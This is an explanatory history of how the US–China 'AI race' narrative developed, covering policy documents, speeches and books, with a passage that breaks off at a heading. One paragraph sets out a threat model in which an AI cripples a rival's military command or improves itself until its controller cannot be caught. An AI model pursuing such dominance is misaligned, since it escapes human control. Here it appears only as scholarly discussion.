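# How the US–China AI race narrative developed, 2017–2026

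## What the AI race narrative claims, and its precedents

In the AI race narrative, American and Chinese work on artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest with a leader, a loser and a prize. Since 2017 politicians, company executives, journalists and scholars have used it to argue for research budgets and limits on chip sales to China, and against regulation at home. Scholars use the word "frame" for a recurring way of presenting a subject that singles out certain aspects as important. People who frame AI as a competition tend to ask who is ahead before they ask who gains from the technology or what could go wrong with it.

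### Four claims in one word

People who call AI a race usually claim that both countries seek the same thing, that one of them is ahead, that being first brings a lasting prize, and that delay is dangerous. Each claim needs different evidence. Plans and budgets can show whether the two governments share a goal. Who leads can be measured, but the answer may differ for models, chips, research papers and use in factories. The claim about a lasting prize is a forecast. Whether delay is dangerous depends partly on that forecast and partly on what the rival would do with the extra time.

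A health official could tell a legislature that American and Chinese firms both want software that finds tumours in scans, and that the American software is about a year better. She could still consistently recommend six more months of testing, because hospitals will buy the software whenever it works, the firm that comes second will still sell plenty of it, and a half-year delay would do the country little harm. She would be accepting the common goal and the American lead, but rejecting the claims that the prize is lasting and that waiting is dangerous. If she described the same facts as a race, many of her listeners would assume those two claims as well.

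The race narrative depends most on the claim that the winner's prize will last. In its strongest version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the writer Dan Wang described in a December 2025 letter how the idea shapes opinion in Silicon Valley. Wang sketched two routes to such an advantage. An AI far more capable than people might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or it might keep improving itself until nobody could catch up with the laboratory or state that controlled it.

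Wang doubts the conclusion. Chinese laboratories were behind at the time of writing, but not by years, and would probably follow an American breakthrough closely. Unless the advantage proved decisive at once, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who discusses Wang's letter in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, is also uneasy about a metaphor that implies a finish line, but he sees more merit in the opposing view. He notes that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, though it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made such a difference in the Cold War. For Roggeveen, the importance of being first in AI depends on whether it will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for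 advantage.

### Race, arms race, innovation race, cold war

Speakers often swap these terms freely, although each carries its own picture of the rival and points to its own remedies.

| Term | The rival is | Remedies it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Race | a runner on the same track, who need not be an enemy | run faster, or slow the other runner down |
| Innovation race | a scientific and commercial competitor, who may also be a customer, supplier or co-author | research money, education, immigration, wider use of the technology |
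| Arms race | a military threat who answers every purchase with another | build more weapons, or negotiate limits on them |
| Cold war | a hostile political system, opposed across trade, alliances and ideas | containment, rival blocs, separate supply chains, and sometimes détente |

The "AI arms race" version of the narrative treats AI as a weapon or a source of military power. The "AI Cold War" version likens the rivalry to the US–Soviet contest, including its clash of political systems. Both lend themselves to securitisation, political scientists' term for presenting an issue as a threat to national security to justify exceptional measures.

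"Arms race" has a fairly settled meaning in political science, and AI does not fit it well. In *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, Diehl and Lambach (2022) define an arms race as a contest in which two or more states push each other to acquire more or better weapons. They found no such spiral in AI, because military spending on it was too small and the rivalry centred on research by private technology companies. AI is also at most a component of a weapon, not a weapon itself. They quote the scholar Peter Asaro, who thought "math race" would be more accurate.

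They make an exception for autonomous weapons, where each side's uncertainty about the other could lead to wasteful military effort. They also concede that a superintelligence might upset the nuclear balance and set off a real arms race, but they consider superintelligence a long way off. They made that judgement two months before the release of ChatGPT, and it has held up less well than their definition. Their practical advice to keep the debates about general innovation, superintelligence and autonomous weapons separate does not depend on that judgement.

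Diehl and Lambach also say that governments want to lead in AI partly for status, because technological success brings international recognition. That recognition does depend on who is ahead, which may help explain why race language appeals to leaders even where the economic or military value of being first is doubtful.

### Borrowed history and technical terms

People who use the narrative refer to a few events that Americans remember. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, alarming an American public that had assumed its own country was ahead. A "Sputnik moment" is thus an event said to reveal that a rival has caught up. The space race was the US–Soviet competition that followed, and most Americans think their country won it by landing astronauts on the Moon in 1969. The Manhattan Project analogy compares a proposed state-backed AI programme with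 the American programme of 1942–1946 that built the atomic bomb.

The historical comparisons support different claims about the AI race. Sputnik supports the claim that one country is ahead. The Moon landing supports the claim that the race has a finish line, though reaching it first gave the United States no lasting dominance over other countries. The atomic bomb is the best precedent for the claim that the winner gets a prize, but the American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949.

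A few technical terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, although since September 2026 the White House has also preferred the word for AI in general. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run such models. Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. Officials who want to preserve a lead use export controls because chips, unlike ideas, have to cross a border physically.

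Open-weight releases and distillation also make a lead harder to keep. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### The Pentagon's Third Offset

Some news coverage described AI as a race before 2017, and American officials and researchers had already made several of the claims that make up the narrative, though rarely together and seldom about China alone. The Pentagon came closest to the full narrative. On 15 November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative that became known as the Third Offset. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) traces the name to two earlier efforts to offset the Soviet advantage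 in numbers with technology: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, then precision-guided weapons and stealth from the mid-1970s. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, was the main force behind the Third Offset.

Work was chiefly worried about missiles. While the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia had built air defences and accurate long-range weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. The Third Offset began as an attempt to counter these with AI and autonomous machines, not as a contest in which both sides sought the same technology. But in a 2014 paper with Shawn Brimley, a former White House official, Work also warned that foreign powers could move toward robotic warfare faster than the slow American defence bureaucracy.

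AI's place in the plan grew over time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*, Hagel named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing as promising fields. Gentile and colleagues found that some of the initiative's leaders stressed AI, while others cared little which technology gave the military its edge, and that Work himself expressed both views. By May 2016, Work was defining the whole strategy in terms of AI. He said in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) that the Third Offset rested on the hypothesis that advances in AI and autonomy would lead to a new era in which people and machines fight as teams.

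Work thought delay was dangerous but did not expect any technological advantage to be permanent. In a talk a year after Hagel's launch (Department of Defense transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*), he described a network linking learning machines, decision aids for commanders, equipment to assist soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons. He said this would not bring "an enduring 40-year advantage." Breaking Defense reported his reasoning that commercial firms were driving the technology, software crosses borders easily, and Russia and China could exploit the same advances. American forces would have to keep advancing as their rivals tried to catch up.

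Work did claim one enduring advantage, which was political. He argued that if an authoritarian rival had to copy the American way of fighting, the change would alter its military and eventually its society, and make war less likely. He offered no evidence for this in the talk, but the argument ties military AI to a contest between political systems, as the AI Cold War version of the narrative would later do.

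The strategy originated largely in concern about China. Gentile and colleagues describe 1990s wargames, at a think tank where Work later served, that modelled the enemy on a rising China. They also describe a Pentagon office that Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, set up in 2012 specifically to counter new Chinese capabilities. But the strategy always paired China with Russia, whose invasion of Ukraine in 2014 did much to make it acceptable to talk about great-power competition. Work and others complained that until the end of President Barack Obama's second term, the White House would not accept language calling China a potential adversary because it was trying to build a friendlier relationship. NDU Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 military planners were still organising their work around a "4+1" list of Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and violent extremism.

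Before returning to the Pentagon in 2014, Work ran the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that Diehl and Lambach credit with later promoting the term "AI arms race" among policymakers.

### The 2015 letter and the 2016 White House reports

AI researchers had meanwhile used the phrase for nearly the opposite purpose. On 28 July 2015, at a major AI conference, they released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter was about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. An early count in the copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, gives 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other signatories. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google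 DeepMind.

The letter's signatories reasoned that if any major military power pushed ahead, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would soon buy them on the black market. On this account, being first brings no lasting advantage. The letter does not name China or any other country, and it proposes a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its prediction was untested and covered a class of weapons, not AI as a whole. People who later spoke of an "AI arms race" to urge their own side on borrowed the phrase but left out the letter's argument against racing.

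The Obama White House treated AI mostly as a domestic matter. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, seven months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The council judged that AGI was at least decades away and that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Most of the report's 23 recommendations concerned areas such as open data, safe vehicles and drones, fairness, training and basic research.

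The council called AI strategically important and wanted early warning of changes abroad. In Recommendation 11, it said the government should monitor the state of AI in other countries, especially their progress toward milestones, but it did not name the countries. It discussed international relations mainly in terms of cooperation, and the governments it listed as partners in bilateral talks on AI were Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy. It reported no support for a ban on autonomous weapons, only a 2012 Pentagon directive that neither prohibited nor encouraged them and required senior officials to review each one.

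The report argued for faster AI development without citing a rival. Jason Furman, then Obama's chief economist, wanted much faster innovation in AI and robotics to raise productivity, and said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council asked for a steady increase.

White House officials had begun to compare the United States with China that autumn. A companion plan for federal research, which EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes briefly, compared the two countries' output of research papers. The third document, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December and dealt with the effects of automation on American jobs. Diehl and Lambach seem right that the administration's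 plans were not explicitly military and aimed mainly to make the United States a competitive place to develop AI.

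## 2017: China's AI plan and Putin's remark

China's cabinet, the State Council, finished *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, nine months after the first of the Obama White House's AI reports. The plan set national targets for AI, with dates. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, made the whole text available in English within two weeks. Americans who describe AI as a race often cite the plan as proof that China means to win, and the text supports that reading much better on some points than on others.

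### Three stages to 2030

The State Council set goals for China's standing in AI, and for the size of its AI industry, at three dates.

| Year | Standing China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | in step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | world-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
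| 2030 | world-leading overall, and the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. The State Council did not define "core" or "related" industries, so anyone checking the targets has to decide what to count.

China's AI plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". It described the major developed countries as using AI to strengthen their economies and security, and called for China to build a "first-mover advantage". It also acknowledged that China was behind. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world for research papers and patents and led in voice and image recognition, but it lacked major original results in theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

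The plan is therefore decent evidence that China wanted what other countries wanted, knew it was behind and felt some urgency. It is much weaker evidence that winning the AI race would bring a lasting advantage. The plan never names the United States, and the benefits it describes are mostly economic, chiefly new growth for a country with an ageing population and a difficult economic reform under way. Long stretches of the text deal with farms, hospitals, courts and parcel sorting.

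Military use is one of the plan's six main tasks and gets one short section. The State Council wanted AI to support command, defence equipment and "military deduction" (the translators' term, probably for wargaming). It also wanted civilian researchers to join defence projects and defence technology to move into civilian use. The general sections also mention national defence repeatedly, so Americans who read the plan as partly military were right.

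The plan devotes at least as much space to domestic security. The State Council wanted video analysis and biometric identification for the police, and hoped AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to help keep society stable. Americans who later contrasted democratic with authoritarian AI could cite these passages.

The plan also called for initial ethical norms in some areas by 2020, the ability to assess and control AI's safety by 2025, and fuller laws by 2030. It proposed holding developers accountable for their designs and punishing violations of privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the surveillance it also called for. It promised that China would take part in the global governance of AI and work with other countries on shared problems such as safety supervision. It favoured open-source sharing and invited foreign companies to open research centres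 in China. Much of this cooperation would also help China compete, since the plan encouraged Chinese firms to buy foreign companies and aimed to recruit the world's best researchers.

### What a plan does in the Chinese system

The State Council addressed the plan to every provincial government and ministry and told them to "carefully implement" it. The plan set no overall budget. A new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was to oversee the work. The effect of such a plan depends on how others respond. Ministries write narrower plans, provinces and cities set up pilot zones and industrial parks, and companies and investors learn which projects officials are likely to favour. By January 2018 the industry ministry had issued a three-year action plan with some measurable goals, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

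In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and they describe the bureaucracy as "lurching into motion" afterwards. The State Council seems to have accepted the companies' lead. It left the choice of technology mainly to them and kept planning, support, regulation and ethical rules for the government.

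A target in a plan like this is more a signal than a forecast. A province can comply by building an AI park, even if nothing useful comes of it. American readers who took the dates as a schedule that Beijing could simply carry out probably overestimated the Chinese state.

In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, called the plan a major step toward making China a global leader in science and technology. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later traced that ambition to AlphaGo's victories over human Go champions. The translators' own analysis, published alongside the text in DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), was more reserved and treated the plan as part of a worldwide enthusiasm for AI that had already filled Chinese cities with flashy conferences and chatbot start-ups.

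### Putin's open lesson

The most quoted sentence about the AI race came from Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, rather than from anyone in the US or China. On 1 September 2017 he spoke to students in the city of Yaroslavl at a televised "open lesson" for the start of the school year, which organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), were mostly career advice. He told the students that Russia had to advance to keep its sovereignty, because other countries had more people and better technology. He called those countries competitors and added that he was not talking about enemies.

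Later in the session, Putin called AI the future of all humankind, with huge opportunities and threats that were hard to foresee, and said that whoever led in it would become "the ruler of the world". AP's *Putin* (2017) reported that he then said "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". According to GantNews, he promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share the technology with the rest of the world, as it did its nuclear technology. Nuclear exports bring Russia money and influence, so the offer was less generous than it sounds, but Putin was still warning against a monopoly.

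The military reading of his remark had some basis too. According to AAP's *Putin* (2017), he predicted the same day that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender.

Putin's sentence about ruling the world spread without the rest of his remarks. AP's story included his comments on monopoly and sharing, but its headline mentioned only that the leader in AI "will rule world". WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* opened with a joke about Putin giving students tips on "planetary domination". Within three days, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) noted that some "more excitable outlets" were reporting a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. By November, the preface to an American report on China's military quoted the sentence alone, directly after mentioning the State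 Council's plan. Putin's remark had become part of the case about China, although Russia was not among the leaders in AI.

Elon Musk responded on Twitter on 4 September. He named China and Russia, and wrote that he thought competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, whose signatories also saw the contest itself as the danger.

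### Eric Schmidt's three dates

In early November 2017, Eric Schmidt summarized the Chinese plan in a speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that Robert Work had once run. Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. According to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said he had read the plan and found it simple. In his summary, China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025, and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

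Schmidt's version was much sharper than the State Council's plan. The State Council had hoped to lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and had not mentioned overtaking the United States. Schmidt wanted to provoke a response. He compared the situation to the Sputnik moment and called for a national strategy, more federal money for research (which President Donald Trump had proposed cutting in his budget) and visas for foreign experts, including the Iranian computer scientists he wanted to hire at Google. He said he did not care whether the country acted out of fear or a wish to lead.

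Schmidt's own forecast was milder. When an audience member asked how likely the United States was to stay dominant for five years, he answered that he assumed its lead would last that long. He said China might be at about the same level by then, but he found it hard to see how it could have moved ahead.

Press coverage focused on the dates Schmidt had attributed to Beijing. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented his summary of the plan as his own prediction. The Washington Examiner's *Google* attributed the ambition to China's military and moved the date for overtaking the United States up to 2020. In December, the CNAS commentary *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) gave 2025 as the year by which China had announced it would lead the world, five years earlier than in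 the plan. The inaccuracies had begun at the event itself, where a State Department official told Schmidt he had said China would be ahead by 2020.

Schmidt disagreed with other parts of the narrative. He told the same official that China's progress did not necessarily amount to an arms race. He also doubted that limits on exporting AI would work, because too many people understood the mathematics and there was no equivalent of fissile material to control. He said battles between superintelligences belonged in the "movie department", and he responded to Musk's warnings by saying that AI would lead to less conflict.

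### The dates against the record

In August 2020 even Schmidt still treated a Chinese lead as hypothetical. He warned that if the United States did not act, "in 10 or 20 years" Americans would ask how they could have missed it (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). In April 2025 CNAS's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* described American leadership as "no longer guaranteed", which implies that the United States still led. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though they are the best open-weight models in the world.

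China was not "better than us" in every area by 2025, and it is not now. It is too early to judge the 2030 date. Schmidt's personal estimate of possible parity by about 2022 also seems to have been too early, though he was right that China would not be ahead by then. The State Council's own goal for 2025 has held up better, partly because leading the world in "some" technologies is a modest aim.

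The missed dates are weaker evidence against the alarm than they seem, because the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Schmidt had doubted that this kind of limit would work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by using export-compliant chips and models that need less compute. Nobody can say with much confidence where they would be without the controls.

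### Kania's "Battlefield Singularity" and other warnings

Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, gave a more careful account of the military side at the end of November. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) drew on Chinese-language plans, articles and military writings. Its title comes from an idea among some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, that combat will at some point move too fast for human minds to follow. Kania thought the Chinese military might be more willing than the American one to take people out of decisions to gain an advantage, but that it probably also worried about losing control. She wrote that it appeared to have no formal AI strategy and that its officers likely disagreed among themselves.

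Kania's evidence on who was ahead was mixed. Chinese researchers had published more on deep learning than Americans since 2014, and Chinese teams had dominated a leading image-recognition contest two years running. But LinkedIn data showed 50,000 people in AI jobs in China, against 850,000 in the United States. LinkedIn was much more widely used in the United States than in China, so the real gap was probably smaller. Kania concluded that China still lagged in cutting-edge research but might equal or surpass the United States.

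Kania also found that Chinese officers had studied American military programmes closely and feared a "generational gap" between the two forces. Each military was using the other's plans as a reason to hurry. She recommended more research funding and better policies to attract talent, and wanted Washington to look for ways to reduce the risks of an arms race.

Journalists paid less attention to that last recommendation. The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) presented her report as news that China was no longer a distant second in the "AI arms race". The same week, Robert Work and the data firm Govini published a report warning that the American military could either lead the coming revolution or "fall victim to it". O'Connor (2017) wrote that the United States risked falling behind, but the article was headlined *U.S. Is Losing to Russia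 and China in War for Artificial Intelligence*. That November, the NZ Herald reported, members of both parties in Congress introduced bills to tighten the rules on foreign investment, amid concern about Chinese acquisitions of American technology.

### A sponsored article and a "sales pitch"

Some of the people raising the alarm had a commercial interest in doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the narrative, cites as an early example a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They wrote that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a technological contest that would matter at least as much as the space race. Booz Allen stood to gain if the Pentagon agreed, and Schmidt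 had a similar interest when he asked for visas for people Google wanted to hire. These interests do not make the claim wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* made public a claim that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, had reportedly made in 2017. According to Transformer's account of the magazine's investigation, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

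The story calls for some caution because it came out nine years after the event, in an article that was largely about whether people who had worked with Altman trusted him, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). But no public evidence of such a Chinese programme has appeared since. The nearest thing in the State Council's plan was a national research "megaproject" that covered many fields, from swarms of machines to human–machine teamwork, and did not set AGI as a goal. Transformer also found no reference to AGI in the government's later AI Plus initiative, and no sign that Beijing had tried to centralise compute, as a state-led push for AGI would probably require. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise treats the race to AGI as a misleading account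 of Chinese strategy, which it says is aimed at long-term development.

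## 2018–2021: "AI superpowers" and the "AI Cold War"

Most of the people who raised the alarm in 2017 worked in or around the American government. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, published on 25 September 2018, made a fuller case that China could win. Lee was an investor in Beijing who had run Google's business in China before starting a fund that backed Chinese AI companies. Four weeks after the book came out, *Wired* published the essay that popularised the phrase "AI Cold War". Both the book and the essay argued against an arms race, but people who thought the United States was already in one adopted a good deal of their vocabulary.

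### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment

DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Kai-Fu Lee called these victories China's Sputnik moment. A Western company had mastered an ancient Chinese game that many people in China had thought machines could not win.

The comparison is older than Lee's book. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) notes that two professors who had advised on the State Council's AI plan had already used it. The dates suggest that the Go matches had a modest influence on Chinese policy. Beijing had already linked AI to its "Internet Plus" programme for the digital economy, which began in 2015, so it did not discover the subject through Go. But AI was not among the 15 large national science projects the government announced in July 2016, and officials added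 it seven months later. The first match may well have hurried them. The second came too late to explain much, because the State Council finished its plan about six weeks afterwards.

### From discovery to implementation

Lee thought researchers had already made the decisive discovery in AI, deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from a very large number of examples instead of following rules written by people. He saw the remaining work as implementation, which meant applying the method in one business after another. A company that wants software to approve small loans, for instance, needs competent engineers and the records of millions of borrowers, but no new theory. Lee therefore expected a country with many good engineers to do better than one with a few brilliant scientists.

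Lee argued that China had three further advantages. Its companies held more data on customers because people did so much through their phones and privacy rules were fairly loose. Lee wrote that if data was the new oil, China was the new Saudi Arabia. Its entrepreneurs were fast and aggressive because they had survived a market in which rivals copied each other with little legal restraint. Its government also gave the industry money and prestige.

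Lee's fund stood to gain if investors believed all this, but his conclusions were milder than the book's reputation suggests. *Is There an AI Cold War?* (Bryson and Malikova, 2021) quotes a 2019 article in which he wrote that "an AI arms race would be a grave mistake" and compared AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons. In the book he also worried about unemployment among office workers in both countries.

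Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, overturned two of Lee's premises. Discovery was not over, since the models depend on a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and on years of research into training at ever larger scale. The most useful data also changed, because language models learn mainly from text, much of it public and in English, and gain very little from records of phone payments. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found scholars listing the dominance of English in training text among China's handicaps, along with its shortage of computing power, a factor that hardly figured in the case for China in 2018.

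Lee's confidence in Chinese engineers and founders has held up better, given how close their models now are to American ones. Whether China is good at implementation remains disputed. Ding's later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argued that China is weak at spreading new technology through its economy, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. Ding told The Wire China that the United States does this better. If he is right, China was never the likely winner even in the kind of contest Lee expected.

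### How "AI Cold War" spread

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, had used a similar phrase in January 2018. *Risk 3* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2018) listed a "global tech cold war" among the year's main political risks. It described a tight race in AI and supercomputing whose winner could dominate for decades, a struggle over whose equipment other countries would buy, and an internet breaking into separate parts. In 2017, Eurasia Group had published a joint report with Lee's fund that credited China with an advantage in data.

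In October Bremmer and Nicholas Thompson, then the editor of *Wired*, published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". They dated the rivalry to China's 2017 plan and agreed that Beijing was using AI to strengthen authoritarian rule, but they proposed dropping the cold war rhetoric and working with China on common rules and standards. Heeks and He trace the term to this essay, although Bremmer and Thompson wrote that talk of a "new cold war arms race" in AI was everywhere in the American media by midsummer. They traced that talk to an article on the dangers of AI by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. Bryson and Malikova suspect that Lee did more to spread the term, by objecting to the comparison.

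Others soon used similar language without the warning, while some objected to the language itself. In November 2018 Henry Paulson, a former Treasury secretary, spoke of an "economic iron curtain" between the two countries. A month later Graham Webster, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, asked people in *MIT Technology Review* to stop calling the relationship a cold war. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* criticized the "near-daily invocations of the Cold War" under President Trump. In October 2020 *Politico* published an article about an "Artificial Intelligence Cold War on the horizon". In May 2021 *Nature* published *Stop the emerging AI cold war* (Garcia, 2021).

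The language also entered the Democratic presidential primary. Pete Buttigieg said in a June 2019 debate that China was using technology "for the perfection of dictatorship". Later that year, as Pascal and Hwang (2019) reported, Andrew Yang said the United States might be losing the AI arms race to China. Both men were criticising a Republican president's record, which suggests that the parties were not much divided on the subject at the time.

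### Two systems and two blocs

Besides the clash of political systems, people who call the rivalry a cold war usually claim that other countries will have to join one side's technology bloc, and often that AI itself helps autocracies.

*Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (Belfer Center, August 2020), by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, argued at length that AI might disprove an assumption Americans had held since the Soviet collapse, that authoritarian governments would eventually fail. Allison, a Harvard political scientist, was already known for the "Thucydides trap", his theory that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, though other scholars have criticised his choice of historical cases. Schmidt, who by then chaired the National Security Commission on AI, thought the Soviet Union "might well have won the Cold War" with the data tools that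 Amazon has today. The reasoning seems to be that authoritarian governments used to fail partly because they knew too little about what their citizens and factories were doing, and that AI gives them this information.

Allison and Schmidt had decent evidence that the Chinese Communist Party had acquired strong tools of control. They reported, for example, that the government had given four facial recognition companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion photographs. They had much less evidence that these tools improve how a country is governed, and relied largely on a comparison between managing Party members and managing Amazon's subscribers. Ding had found in 2018 that China's "social credit" scheme for rating citizens consisted mostly of local trials and depended on private companies for its technology.

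It is also unclear why a threat of this kind calls for a race. Chinese police can use facial recognition whether or not an American laboratory has a better model. An American lead would help mainly in third countries, by giving them an alternative to Chinese technology. The claim about blocs is therefore important. Thompson and Bremmer feared that the resulting alignments would look "uncomfortably close" to the security pacts of the Cold War.

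### The case that China might win

Allison and Schmidt called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI. They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years, but thought China would then catch up and quickly pull ahead unless Americans made a national effort. Citing Lee's book, they wrote that President Xi Jinping reacted to AlphaGo by setting the targets for 2020 to 2030. This account gives Xi a larger and more personal role than Ding found in a process that also involved ministries, cities and companies with their own interests. Allison and Schmidt also misidentified the champion AlphaGo beat in 2017 as Lee Sedol; it was Ke Jie.

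Their indicators included:

- 900 million Chinese users of WeChat Pay, against 22 million American users of Apple Pay
- five of every ten dollars of venture capital for AI in 2018 going to Chinese start-ups, and four to American ones
- 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in China, against 116 in the United States
- about 185,000 computer science graduates a year in China, against 65,000
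- a forecast by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that China would lead in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers by 2025

Some of these measures have little to do with AI. Americans who pay by credit card don't need Apple Pay, and most of the supercomputers on that list were not built to train AI models. The figures on money, graduates and research papers are better evidence, and they showed China rising quickly.

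Allison and Schmidt borrowed Lee's distinction and wrote that China would have the advantage if the next decade was one of implementation, and the United States if it brought new breakthroughs. They also expected the United States to stay ahead in advanced semiconductors, but thought that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power". The following years brought breakthroughs that needed enormous computing power, which favoured the United States on both counts. The American lead lasted the five years they gave it. China has not pulled ahead since, but a little over a year is little time to test the rest of the forecast.

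### Measuring the gap

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had tried to measure the gap more systematically in March 2018. He divided what AI needs into hardware, data, research and a commercial sector, and estimated each country's share of the world total in all four. China scored 17 and the United States 33 on his "AI Potential Index", the unweighted average of the four shares.

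| What AI needs | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | semiconductor production (2015); funding for makers of one type of AI chip (2017) | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference (2015) | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | number of AI companies (2017); investment (2012–2016); start-up funding (2017) | 25.9% | 41.1% |

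The index can also test Lee's view that data matters most. Ding calculated that the two countries would tie only if data were more than four times as important as each of the other inputs, though his figures put the multiple at a little over five.

He called the index a first estimate and listed many of its weaknesses. The number of phone users is a crude measure of data, and exceptional talent is hard to count. Some of the figures were already out of date. China received only 6.6 percent of the world's AI investment between 2012 and 2016, but 48 percent of start-up funding in 2017, more than the United States. Leaving out the older investment figure would raise China's score only to about 20. The equal weights now look like the larger problem. Hardware was China's weakest area by far, and it became much more important once developers began training large language models, so the index probably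 understated the American advantage.

In November 2018 Ding, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner reviewed Lee's book in the *Foreign Affairs* essay "Beyond the AI Arms Race". They said Lee encouraged zero-sum thinking, the assumption that one country's gain must be the other's loss. They also thought he exaggerated what Chinese state investment achieved and how widely Chinese data could be used, and that he paid too little attention to kinds of AI other than deep learning. Their point about data has held up, but Lee was closer to the truth about deep learning, which is the basis of today's leading models.

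### Market value and patents

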